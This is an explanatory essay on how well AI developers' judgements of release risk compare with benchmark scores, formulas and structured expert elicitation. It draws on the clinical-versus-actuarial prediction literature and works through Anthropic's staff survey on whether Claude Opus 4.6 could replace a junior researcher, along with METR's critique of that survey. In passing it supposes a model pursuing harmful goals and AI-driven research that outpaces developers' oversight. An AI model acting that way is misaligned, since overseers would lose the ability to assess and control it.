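# How accurately AI developers judge the risks of systems they release, compared with scored assessments

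## Judgement, scores and how to tell which is more accurate

Before a company releases an AI system, someone judges how much harm it could do, and someone decides whether to release it. The judgement may rest on experience and a reading of the evidence, or on a test score, a formula or a set procedure for questioning experts. Which approach is more accurate is an empirical question, but it is unusually hard to answer for AI because the harms that the judgements would be checked against are rare, and the release decision often prevents them.

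### Who judges, and what the judgement decides

Developers do most of the judging themselves. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with the release. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires the board and a separate trust to approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' systems already pose.

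Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported a revision of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes.

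Sign-off is the decision by a responsible person or body to approve a release. It depends largely on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold release. OpenAI uses two thresholds. A system that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. The company had run additional evaluations but still wrote "We now believe", which is fair because someone had to decide what the results meant.

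### What counts as risk

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk, following the EU's AI Act, as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Harm means damage or loss to people, property or the environment. Both probability and severity matter, because few boards would treat a 50% chance of losing $2 million like a 1% chance of losing $100 million, even though the expected loss is the same.

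The largest developers concentrate on unlikely but very severe risks. OpenAI calls a harm "severe" if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers cannot build a track record of forecasting such events by waiting for them to happen.

Estimating a risk is also different from accepting it. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that the release decision combines technical judgement with moral judgement about what society will tolerate. Accuracy applies only to the technical part, so two people can agree that a risk has a 1% probability and still disagree about whether to release the system, without either having made a forecasting error.

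### Unaided estimates and scored assessments

An unaided estimate is a person's judgement of a risk made without a fixed scoring method. For example, an engineer who has tested a model for a month might tell a committee there is "maybe a one in twenty chance" of serious misuse. She may have seen a great deal of data, but her estimate is unaided because she had no rule, fixed beforehand, for turning that data into a number.

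A scored assessment is a risk judgement produced by a fixed procedure. It comes in three main kinds:

- A benchmark score is a system's result on a fixed set of test tasks. HELM Safety, for instance, covers five benchmarks and yields a single averaged score, which readers commonly take as a measure of a model's safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026).
- A formula score is a number computed from rated items by a rule set in advance. Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, have used one to rate the risk that an arrested person will miss a hearing or commit a new offence, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) draws on a randomised trial of its effect on judges.
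- Structured elicitation is a set procedure for collecting, discussing and combining experts' numerical estimates. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a given AI model's help. The experts answered alone, saw one another's figures, discussed them and revised, and the researchers averaged the final answers.

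All of these procedures still depend on human judgement, because somebody chooses the test tasks, the weights or the experts, and that choice can tilt the result. *agent-risk* (2026), which sets out a method for assessing changes to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions), warns that a deployer could pick settings that favour approval. To guard against this, it suggests declaring the settings and the decision rule before reading the results.

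### From a test result to a probability of harm

A benchmark usually measures what a system can do, or how it behaves, on test tasks, but harm occurs outside those tests. Murray and colleagues call capabilities "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk", and their own scenario shows how much else risk depends on. It has six components: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, three successive probabilities of success (getting into a company's systems, deploying malware, achieving the attack's aims) and the damage per successful attack. The experts estimated only one of these, the probability of success in deploying malware.

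Most safety benchmarks provide little information about the severity or probability of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of outputs that fell into one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used. The failure rate is also a poor estimate of probability, because it depends on which prompts the designers chose to include.

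One partial repair is to weight the failure rate by how often people actually make the kind of request in question:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Yu and colleagues apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It answered 2.2% of the test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity, and refused the rest. On refusals alone, the second category looks about twice as bad. But requests in that category were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real chatbot conversations (0.14% against 0.05%). Multiplying the two rates gives roughly 7 answered requests per 100,000 for hate and toxicity, about six times the figure for self-harm, which is roughly 1 per 100,000. (The published figures for two other categories, violence and sexual content, do not follow from this formula.) These estimates measure only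 how often the model answers such requests, not whether anyone acted on an answer or whether the answer made any difference.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found a gap between the tests' intended usefulness and their actual usefulness for evaluating deployed systems. The sample is small, though people who develop benchmarks have good reason to think well of them.

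None of this counts in favour of unaided estimates. A person who reads the same test results and states a probability also has to infer the likelihood of harm from them, but nobody else can see how she did it.

### Calibration and the Brier score

One way to compare the accuracy of two forecasters is to check their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them should happen.

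The Brier score puts a single number on accuracy. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if an incident happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a company makes ten releases and an incident follows three of them. A forecaster who said 10% each time was off by 0.9 on three releases and by 0.1 on seven, so her score is (3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.25. A forecaster who said 30% each time was more accurate, with a score of (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21.

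The winner is perfectly calibrated on these ten releases, but his forecasts are useless for deciding which to hold back because he gave all ten the same probability. A third forecaster who gave 80% to the three that went wrong and 10% to the other seven would have a Brier score of 0.019. Accuracy therefore includes both calibration and the ability to tell dangerous releases from safe ones, and the Brier score rewards both.

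Ten cases is also a small sample. If the true risk had been 10% in every case, about 7% of such sets of ten would still include three or more incidents, so the first forecaster may have been unlucky.

This kind of checking works well where outcomes are plentiful. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), researchers had language models act as an expert panel and estimate how often AI agents would succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks, without showing them the true results. They report calibration errors of between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points, which they could measure because the results already existed. However, the panel predicted success on benchmarks, so its good calibration does not carry over to forecasts of harm.

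### Why release risk is hard to check

Serious harms are rare. If each release carries a 1% risk of an incident, 100 independent releases will pass without one 37% of the time (0.99^100). A forecaster who said "zero" every time would then get a perfect Brier score, and one who correctly said 1% would do slightly worse. Even at a 3% risk, 100 releases would pass without an incident about one time in twenty. A record without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, and even weaker evidence of which of two forecasters was more accurate when both thought the risk was small.

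Tests can also miss rare kinds of task. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes experiments in which a rare, high-risk kind of task is usually absent from the data used to make a forecast but present in deployment. For example, a kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 requests will be missing from a random test set of 1,000 about nine times in ten, but will appear around 100 times in a million real uses.

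A withheld system has no release outcome to compare with its risk estimate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Without a public release, we can't tell whether this prevented serious harm or the model would have been fine. Unreleased systems tend to be the ones somebody rated as dangerous, so high risk estimates are the ones that tend to go untested.

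Scores can also mislead when people act on a warning. Suppose a reviewer puts the risk of an incident at 30%, engineers make a fix that lowers it to 2%, and no incident occurs. If the scoring ignores the fix, the reviewer's squared error is 0.09, while a colleague who said 2% at the outset gets 0.0004. The reviewer scores worse even though her warning may have been correct and useful. Recording separate forecasts for the system with and without the fix would avoid penalising her, but it would not show whether the 30% was correct, because nobody released the system without the fix.

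When a released system causes harm, someone still has to notice the harm and trace it to the system. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many risks depend so heavily on context that they may become apparent only after deployment, and they propose reporting systems like those in healthcare and transport. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that already classifies reported incidents and rates the severity of the harm. These records help with judging severity, but estimating probability also requires the total number of systems or uses, which a list of incidents does not contain.

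### Accuracy, better decisions and the missing trial

Whether scores or expert judgements are more accurate is a separate question from whether requiring a scored assessment before sign-off improves decisions. A formula might be more accurate than the experts but change nothing, because executives ignore it or because both estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Even a mediocre score might improve decisions if producing it makes a team examine something it would have skipped. It could also make decisions worse if people see a reassuring score and end a discussion that should have continued.

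The court study *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* distinguishes decisions made by a human alone, by the score alone and by a human who has seen the score. Comparing the first two shows which is more accurate, while testing whether requiring a score helps means comparing the human alone with the human who has seen it. The Wisconsin trial randomised only the latter comparison, since judges made every decision.

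Some legal rules already require AI developers to estimate risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards).

To test accuracy directly, researchers would independently collect unaided estimates and scored assessments for a set of AI systems headed for release, seal both, and compare them with the harm that followed. To test the scoring requirement, they would also randomly assign some sign-off decisions to be made with a score and others without. Four searches of a preprint server and one of the web turned up no trial of either kind, but this was a modest search, and a company may have run such a comparison privately.

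The most closely related studies did not check risk judgements against what later happened. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that matches a new AI product with relevant past incidents and offers ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency. The 21 people who tried it appeared to consider a broader range of risks and to justify their judgements with more evidence. In the main reported result, a language model preferred the tool's recommended incidents to those from a generic baseline 86.2% of the time. The researchers also tested the tool on products that appeared later, but did not check whether those products went on to cause harm. In *RiskRAG* (2025), 38 AI developers, along with designers and media professionals, worked with both a baseline risk report and a new kind of report, in random order. Comparing the reports is useful for anyone writing them, but cannot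 show whose estimate was closer to the truth.

The evidence on AI therefore has to come from partial comparisons. The long record of full comparisons comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers have tested human judgement and formulas against the same known outcomes.

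## What medicine and psychology found about judgement and formulas

Psychologists have been comparing expert judgement with formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. In this literature, "clinical" prediction means a person's unaided estimate in any field, and "statistical", "actuarial" or "mechanical" prediction means a formula score. These results are the main reason to expect scores to beat judgement for AI systems too, but how well they support that expectation depends on how strong they are and what kinds of case they cover.

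### The comparisons since 1928

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces comparisons of judgement with formulas back to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He listed 21 facts about each person, such as age, the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

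By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about 20 studies had compared experts' predictions with a formula's. Meehl scored one of them for the experts, but after later critics corrected its statistics, the formula had done at least as well as the experts in every study. The experts often had more information. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicting first-year grades had a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student, while the formula used only an aptitude test and school grades. The counsellors roughly matched the formula for women and did worse for men.

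The best-known review since then is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate. Grove and Meehl report that 64 of the 136 studies clearly favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 clearly favoured the expert, where a clear win meant a margin such as 60% correct against 50%. Judgement therefore did roughly as well or better in 72 studies, or 53%. This record supports the claim that formulas rarely lose, but not the stronger claim that they usually win. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl put the experts' share of wins at no more than 5%, although 8 out of 136 is nearly 6%.

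Grove and Meehl argue that when a formula and human judgement do equally well, the tie should count in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl calculated that reaching a decision in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Cost is a good reason to prefer the formula in a clinic with hundreds of patients, but a poor one for a company deciding whether to release a major AI system, where an assessment costs little compared with what is at stake.

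More experienced experts did not do noticeably better against the formulas, and the eight studies in which experts beat the formulas had no obvious feature in common. A separate meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners also found formulas more accurate, by 13% in the most rigorous group of studies. The two reviews probably share many studies, so the second is only partly independent confirmation.

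The evidence is less clear for medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between doctors and formulas probably come from how readily each gives a positive diagnosis. A doctor who sends more patients for tests will miss fewer illnesses but raise more false alarms, and whether that is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Similarly, a reviewer who blocks twice as many AI releases as her colleague will probably block more of the dangerous ones, even if she is no better at identifying them.

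### Why a simple formula can beat the expert

Formulas like these still need experts. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes made the case for a division of labour: people are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at combining them. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, considered formulas of this type:

score = (weight 1 × cue 1) + (weight 2 × cue 2) + (weight 3 × cue 3)

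A cue is a fact that helps to predict the outcome. In a "proper" linear model, a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes. In an "improper" one, the weights come from somewhere else, such as a guess, or are all equal. The cues need to be on a common scale first, because otherwise a test marked out of 800 would affect the prediction far more than a grade average marked out of 4.

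Suppose a hospital nurse has to decide which of two patients is more likely to be readmitted. She rates each patient from 0 to 10 on previous admissions, missed appointments and lack of help at home, with higher scores meaning more risk. Patient A gets 8, 3 and 4, and patient B gets 5, 6 and 7. With equal weights, A averages 5 and B averages 6, so B is the riskier patient.

In the morning the nurse weighs the cues about evenly and agrees with the formula. By the end of her shift she is tired and pays most attention to the first thing in the file, previous admissions, giving it 60% of the weight and the other two cues 20% each. Patient A now scores 6.2 and patient B 5.6. Her ranking has reversed although neither patient has changed, so she must be wrong one of the two times. The formula may also be wrong about these two patients, but it gives the same answer at any hour, and over hundreds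 of patients that consistency improves accuracy.

The size of the gain depends on how inconsistent the judge is. Think of each judgement as the judge's usual policy plus random variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. Then:

judge's accuracy = policy's accuracy × √(policy variance / (policy variance + random variance))

Accuracy here is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. If a judge's policy alone would correlate 0.40 with outcomes, and the random variance in her judgements is half the policy variance, her accuracy is about 0.33. A formula that copied her policy would achieve 0.40.

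Researchers have built such copies by fitting a formula to an expert's own past predictions, a technique known as bootstrapping. In one study the copies beat 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists whose judgement they imitated. Dawes brought together five studies that also tried random weights (with each cue pointing in the right direction) and equal weights. These are the average correlations with the true outcome:

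| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
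| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in all five studies. Random weights did about as well as the copies, so the judges' sense of which cues mattered most added little once they knew whether each cue raised or lowered the prediction. Some of these figures are uncertain. The 0.19 for the admissions committee, for example, comes from only 23 students.

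Weights matter so little because different weightings of the same cues tend to produce similar scores. If two unrelated cues X and Y vary equally, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Carefully fitted weights can still help. Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas did best across their 136 studies, and that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that bootstrapping, which replaces experts with formulas that copy their judgement, improves on the experts. Forty-three loan officers looked at financial ratios for 60 firms and tried to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt. The officers averaged 74% correct, and the formulas that copied them averaged 72%. A reanalysis that rescaled the ratios found that the formulas did better than the officers. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave 80% correct.

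### The fact that is not in the formula

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. If a formula predicts with high confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he broke his leg this morning, anyone would rightly ignore the prediction. Similarly, someone reviewing an AI system may learn the night before release that an intruder has copied the model, when her checklist has no item for theft.

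People often think they have found an exception to a formula when they haven't. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", although the formula had outperformed clinicians at the same task. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the experts had information that the formula lacked and could have used it to spot exceptions, yet they clearly outperformed the formula in only eight of the studies reviewed.

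This is good evidence against routine overrides, but it doesn't settle how to handle rare disasters. A real broken leg is rare by definition, so spotting one barely changes an expert's average over several hundred ordinary cases. The average is the wrong measure if that one case is a release that would have killed people. A sensible rule would let reviewers override a score in the cautious direction and require them to record the fact that justified it, so that others can check whether such overrides were right.

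### Rating fixed items and then deciding

Structured professional judgement is a compromise between the two methods. An assessor rates every item on a fixed list and then judges the overall risk, without having to add up the ratings. Psychiatrists and psychologists use it to assess whether someone is likely to be violent, often with a 20-item guide called the HCR-20. Developers' sign-off procedures look much like this, since staff run a set of tests and senior people then judge what the results mean.

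Studies have found no clear advantage for this compromise over a formula. In a meta-analysis of tools for predicting violence in the community, the HCR-20 had an effect size of 0.22, while the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which is a formula, had 0.32. The HCR-20's range of uncertainty overlapped with those of several other tools. Researchers also often test the HCR-20 by adding up its item scores, which evaluates the list of items but not the assessor's final judgement.

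A study that Dawes describes separates the two stages better. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, coded what they saw and then gave each case an overall severity rating. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived. But a statistical model that combined the doctors' codes did predict survival, so the doctors had observed useful information that their overall ratings failed to reflect.

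A formula can also use ratings that are matters of opinion. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a formula combined 30 items, some of them highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character. It correctly identified 85% of the patients who did not improve, compared with 49% for the psychiatric staff. A company could likewise keep its experts' ratings of an AI system and use a fixed rule only to combine them.

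Even so, few people would want to rely only on a formula when the stakes are high. A review of tools for predicting violent, sexual and other crime found that they identified low-risk people well, but that the evidence did not support using them alone to decide whether to detain or release someone.

### Optimism and anchoring

Unaided estimates can be consistently wrong in one direction as well as inconsistent, and discussions of AI often mention two causes. Optimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. For example, if a colleague says the risk of an incident is 2% and a worrying test result then arrives, an assessor might raise the estimate only to 4%, while someone who had never heard the 2% would have said 10%.

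Making judgements consistent doesn't fix either problem. A formula based on an optimist's judgements will give optimistic estimates every time, and averaging a team's estimates doesn't remove a bias the whole team shares. Collecting estimates separately before any discussion, as Murray and colleagues did, partly prevents anchoring.

In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue that optimism and anchoring both distort companies' assessments of AI. They also argue that teams have a reason to call risks manageable, because a high rating may delay a launch or require spending on safeguards. This is plausible, but their evidence for the biases comes from general psychology and management research, so it does not show how large the errors are among people who assess AI systems. They also cite failures such as Zillow's home-pricing algorithm, which led to $304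 million in losses. Such a failure may show that someone misjudged a risk, but it does not show that optimism or anchoring was the cause, or that a scored assessment would have caught it.

An assessor's confidence is also a weak guide to accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* covered 36 studies and 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of only 0.15 between their confidence and their accuracy. Differences in confidence therefore account for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. A release committee should give little weight to how certain someone sounds.

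Murphy and Matthews want to replace direct guesses about likelihood and impact with 64 factors that people can observe. To judge the risk of a bias-related incident, for instance, assessors would record whether anyone had tested for bias and how often such incidents had happened before. The method adds up the factors, so it is close to what Burgess did with parolees in 1928.

### Which of the conditions AI releases meet

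The formulas that predicted well were based on many similar cases (Burgess had 3,000 parolees), recorded outcomes, and cues that correlated with those outcomes. AI releases only partly meet these conditions.

The most obvious problem with fitted weights is that developers have too few cases to estimate them for the most serious risks. Dawes reports that fitted weights may need 15 to 20 cases per factor before they beat equal weights. For 64 factors, that means 960 to 1,280 releases with known outcomes. No developer has released nearly that many comparable frontier systems, and a new model may differ from last year's in the ways that make it dangerous.

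Equal weights require much less knowledge, since someone only has to know whether each cue should raise or lower the score. Dawes recommends them even where nobody can measure the outcome. His example is a dispute in Denver over what ammunition the police should use. Researchers asked policymakers which qualities mattered, had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each, and gave the qualities equal weight. This identified a bullet that the experts rated better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. The method separated what the city wanted from what each bullet did, which would also be useful in arguments about AI. But the choice was based on ratings, so the case doesn't show whether the method predicts injuries accurately.

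For AI, it can be unclear even whether a cue indicates more risk or less. A model's skill at breaking into computers can help attackers, but it also helps defenders find weaknesses first. Without recorded outcomes, nobody can check which effect is larger, and adding more cues of this kind would make a score look thorough without making it accurate.

These studies did not measure what a release committee needs to know. Dawes defends correlation as a measure because most social choices involve picking the best from a list, such as the strongest applicants for a course. A release committee has to judge whether one particular system is safe enough, and a formula that ranked ten systems perfectly could still give probabilities that were all ten times too low.

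The conditions are easier to meet for common faults. A widely used chatbot produces so many responses that a developer can count how often a particular fault occurs, compare the count with a forecast and correct the forecasting method before the next release. For a catastrophic misuse that has never happened, a developer has no such count, and the success of formulas with parolees and patients is at best an analogy.

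## Anthropic's staff survey on whether its model could replace a researcher

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of a junior AI researcher. Most of its tests had become too easy to settle the question, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. An outside organisation later read the questionnaire and published a review, so this case has more public documentation than any other finding of this kind based on staff judgement.

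### Why the tests stopped helping

If AI models did most of the work of building better AI models, AI could advance faster than a company could assess and control the risks. Anthropic therefore set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

The tests for this threshold could only rule out a model's ability to replace a researcher. A model that can't speed up a piece of code as much as a junior researcher could in a few days can't do that researcher's job. But a model that passes may still be unable to run a project for a month or notice that it is answering the wrong question. The tests therefore become much less informative once a model starts passing them.

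Opus 4.6 passed most of them. These are the main results that Anthropic published:

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 190 times faster (427 with experimental software) | 100 times |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | 20.96 | 12 |
| Build software that helps a weaker model do a text-based task | 0.975 | 0.9 |
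| Complete scaled-down research projects | 0.613 | 0.6 |
| Forecast a time series (error, so lower is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 65.83% of complex tests | 90% |
| Fix 45 hard software bugs | 21.24 fixed on average | 22.5 |

The model still missed three of the eight marks, although the bug-fixing test belonged to an easier threshold that Anthropic already treated as met. In its *System Card* (2026), published with the model, Anthropic described most of its automated tests as saturated, said it would probably stop using them, and did not base its case on these failures. That was sensible, because a model that does ten times better than required on one research task and falls slightly short on another is hard to place above or below a threshold.

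### What the survey asked

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. It told them to assume improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it take actions and keep track of long tasks). The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

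Staff are worth asking because they know what the job involves, and many of them use the model every day. Anthropic argued that measuring AI's effects on the company's own research could eventually be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks. In *When AI builds itself*, it similarly wrote that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

Choosing whom to ask is harder. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users, who know the model best but may also do the work that is easiest to automate. This time Anthropic included people from general research channels and people who work on infrastructure and maintenance. Some of them will have had less experience with the model, and some of the usage they described involved earlier versions of it.

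Anthropic did not decide in advance how it would turn the answers into a finding. It expected a model at the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most kinds of work, but did not say how many. The survey therefore collected unaided estimates, even though it had fixed questions and produced a count.

Eleven people said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Nearly a third of the group thought the model had reached the threshold or would likely reach it within three months.

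Anthropic then contacted those five people directly. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, and some, for instance, doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the result as 0 out of 16.

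The written comments are more useful than the count because a reader can compare them with what a junior researcher does. Staff thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job and could sometimes finish a week of junior work in less than a day with some help. But they found that it lacked taste, struggled to revise a plan in response to new information and lost track of large codebases.

Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models could well cross the threshold in the near future. Its *Risk Report* (2026), also dated February, used the survey as a main support for its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research, in AI or any other field, was "very low".

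A different survey result might not have changed the release. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a level of security it already applied to Opus 4.6 and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic chose to publish a report of that kind anyway. This was prudent, and it meant a mistaken survey would have done less damage than the survey's importance to the finding suggests.

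### What METR objected to

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the Risk Report between March and May 2026. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found significant problems with the reasoning, most of them concerning the survey.

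The coarse answer options were among the survey's most serious problems. If all 16 people had thought there was a 2% chance that the model could replace a researcher within three months, they would all have ticked "unlikely". They would have ticked the same box if they had all thought the chance was 45%. Anthropic would have reported 0 out of 16 in both cases, even though 2% would support a rating of "very low" and 45% is close to even odds.

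The format also rules out scoring the forecasters later, because a tick doesn't reveal whether a person meant 2% or 45%.

METR was also concerned that Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk. Staff may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries. It classed the concern as a minor issue.

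Anthropic's choice of whom to question matters even if nobody felt pressured. Someone who misread "entry-level" as "senior" might have ticked "unlikely" by mistake, and Anthropic would never have asked her about it. Correcting mistakes on only one side will push the total towards the other. In the cybersecurity study by Murray and colleagues, by contrast, every expert could revise their answers after discussion.

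The survey's wording may have biased answers in the same direction. Its title referred to ASL-4, the stricter level of safeguards under consideration, and staff read in its opening that their answers were one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might anchor people towards understating the model's abilities. This is plausible, but nobody tested a neutral version, so the size of any effect is unknown.

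The sample of 16 is also small. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff would still have said yes after a follow-up, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The original result of five out of 16 is consistent with a true share from about 11% to 59%. A larger sample would narrow those ranges, but it wouldn't correct a misconception common among the staff.

One of the five people whom Anthropic contacted never said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic counted the response as a no, telling METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR classed this as a significant issue in its original review. After the follow-ups, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. The difference is small as evidence about the model, but outside readers had only Anthropic's incorrect summary to rely on.

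### From "cannot replace a researcher" to "very low risk"

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in Anthropic's argument that seem to me to matter more than the survey's wording or sample.

The first concerns speed. Anthropic argued that a model that could not do all of a researcher's work could not yet make research dangerously fast. METR's counterexample is a company where AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the overall direction. Progress there could accelerate enormously even though nobody's job had been fully automated.

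The other gap is in extending the conclusion about AI research to every other field. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning, assuming that models would automate it before fields such as weapons research. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the Risk Report, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

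The months of public use suggest that the staff were right about this model, but that use came after the release, so it can't have justified the decision to release it. The staff were also right on only one yes-or-no question, which a person who always answered "unlikely" would have got right too.

METR's suggested repairs are mostly cheap:

- Add an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people write any percentage.
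- Ask more people, and state what access each had to the model and for how long.
- Use neutral wording.
- Track other signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently new training methods use computing power and how much the company spends on research.

Letting respondents give a percentage would probably help most, because Anthropic could then compare their forecasts with what happened and learn whose judgement to trust.

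METR expected Anthropic to respond to the review by making the missing answer clear and saying that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, a word the Risk Report had left out. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed these changes. The changes would make the description of the survey more accurate without making the survey itself more informative.

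The review was also limited because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, an arrangement METR said it wanted to move away from. Anthropic made no redactions to the review.

### How well people judge what AI does for them

METR's remaining objection was that people may be bad at judging how AI affects their work. It based this on its 2025 randomised trial, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI tools.

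The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, so its result is out of date. A later round with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but METR considered that estimate unreliable, partly because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR has also surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. That sample is much larger, but the survey still relies on self-reports.

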